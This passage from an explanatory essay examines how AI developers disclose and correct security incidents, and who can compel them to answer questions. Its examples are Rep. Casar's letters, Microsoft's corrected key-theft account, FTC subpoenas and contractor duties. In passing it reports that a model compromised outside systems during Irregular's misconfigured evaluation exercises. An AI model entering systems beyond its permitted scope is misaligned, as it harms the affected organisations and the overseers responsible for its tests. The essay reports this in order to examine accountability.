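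Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. Anthropic had written in July that neither company knew about the faulty settings before that date. That doesn't answer the first question, because someone can see a strange connection without understanding its cause, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach.

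He set a new deadline of 15 September. The 9 September assessment covered several of his points, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate reply to the second letter. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) criticized both companies for sending some information but no logs.

A company can avoid an argument over whether it has answered "a majority" of the questions by keeping the questioner's numbering and giving each answer a status. Larkfield might write:

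> 4. Did anyone warn you? **Answered.** Yes, an engineer raised the risk on 12 March. We attach the message with the name removed.
> 5. Please release the server log. **Withheld.** It contains customers' addresses. Our outside investigator has the complete log.
> 6. Did anyone copy the test data? **Unknown.** We expect the backup server's records by 20 June and will write to you then.

Anyone can count these, and the company can republish the list as the answers change.

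### Microsoft's explanation of a stolen key

Microsoft took longer than Anthropic to correct its account of a more serious incident. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft's systems use to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts. They used it to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, whose staff discovered the intrusion in June and reported it to Microsoft.

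On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the results of its investigation. It said a system had crashed in April 2021, the key had ended up in a file recording the crash, and the file had moved to a less secure part of its network. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the theft, but said the hackers had most probably taken the key from there using an engineer's account. It presented the key's presence in the crash file as a finding and said it had corrected the fault.

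Microsoft's September 2023 post expressed uncertainty about the wrong step in its explanation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security failures, found in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had no crash file containing the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until 12 March 2024, when the board was finishing its review and had repeatedly asked whether Microsoft planned a correction. The board criticised Microsoft for leaving the public with the impression that it had found the likely root cause when it hadn't.

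For about four months, then, Microsoft knew that customers were relying on a mistaken explanation. A customer who believed the September post could reasonably think that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw that exposed the key. After the correction, nobody could say how the key had got out, so nobody could be sure that the same route was closed.

Microsoft added its correction to the original post, which Anthropic apparently didn't do. Anthropic was much faster, withdrawing its July explanation after 41 days, and was franker about why it had been wrong. A company could reasonably be expected to correct the original post and to be prompt and frank about the error.

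The board had no power to demand documents. It relied on Microsoft's cooperation and on publishing its findings whether or not the company liked them. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board doesn't appear to have published a review since. A developer that leaves a wrong explanation online today is therefore less likely to face a public body that keeps asking when the developer will correct it.

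### Who can compel an answer

| Who asks | Can they compel an answer? | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members of Congress | No | If either side publishes it |
| A congressional committee | Yes, with a subpoena | Often, through hearings and reports |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes, with a court's help if necessary | Usually only if it brings a case |
| A party to a lawsuit | Yes, if a judge finds the request relevant | Only what reaches the public court file |
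| A customer | Only as far as the contract allows | Rarely |

A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. On 2 April 2026, two days after news of the Claude Code leak broke, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic about it. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*, he also raised the company's changes to its safety policies, the risk of misuse and its exposure to outside attacks. He warned that the United States would lose an advantage if someone replicated Claude, though the leaked files contained the coding program and not the model. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply. A narrower letter asking for the 30 March release log would have been harder to answer in general terms.

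Casar's letters were more effective because they were specific and because he published a list of what was missing. The members knew the limits of a letter, and on 10 August they wrote to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking him to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The Next Web found no sign that day that Johnson had agreed. Casar and Gottheimer are Democrats, and the majority party controls the committees that issue subpoenas. Democrats will have that majority from January 2027, so the committees could then use subpoenas to get answers to the same questions.

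The FTC can already compel companies to provide documents and testimony. In October, CBS News reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands.

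The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so the wording of an incident report could become evidence. A company that makes an honest mistake in a report and corrects it two months later is in a fairly good position. Its position is much worse if it admits the mistake in an internal email but leaves the public statement unchanged. Individuals can also be prosecuted. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a breach from the agency.

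The public may still learn little from compelled answers. The FTC generally keeps the documents it collects confidential, and an investigation can end without a case or any explanation. Anthropic has warned that this investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. That gives the company a reason to cooperate, but also to have lawyers check every sentence it publishes, which could make its future reports slower and vaguer.

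In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other and question witnesses under oath. The organisations whose systems Claude entered could presumably sue, but a case might take years, judges often let companies keep technical records secret, and a settlement would probably end the search for documents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer when asked whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

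Victims have their own evidence. Hugging Face's postmortem gave the public a second account of OpenAI's breach, based on different records. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations in its incidents, presumably to protect them, so outsiders can't ask them for their side. Anthropic could offer to publish victims' statements, anonymously if necessary.

Customers that have negotiated a right to audit the company or receive its incident reports, as a bank or government department may have, can ask for more than the public gets. An ordinary subscriber almost certainly has no such right. A large customer can also threaten to leave, which may get answers faster than a subpoena, though other customers won't learn what it was told.

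Contractors are the hardest to get answers from. Irregular had run tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all three companies confirmed that a model had compromised outside systems during Irregular's exercises. When Martin asked whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that the company couldn't give further details. The spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents.

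Only Irregular knows how many clients used the faulty environment. Anthropic could search all 481 million of its transcripts perfectly and still learn nothing about a test that Irregular ran for another client. Irregular may have promised its clients confidentiality, but it could have given the number without naming them.

A developer can do something about this before the next incident, because it writes the contract. On 31 August, Anthropic published the practices it now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They cover isolation, checks before a test, clear limits in the instructions and live monitoring. They don't include keeping the logs for a set period, telling other affected clients or answering an investigator's questions. Larkfield could require all of these from its own contractors in a few lines:

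> You will keep all logs from our tests for two years. If you find a fault that could have affected our tests, you will tell us within 24 hours and say how many other clients used the same environment. You will answer questions from any investigator we appoint, and we may publish your answers after removing other clients' names.
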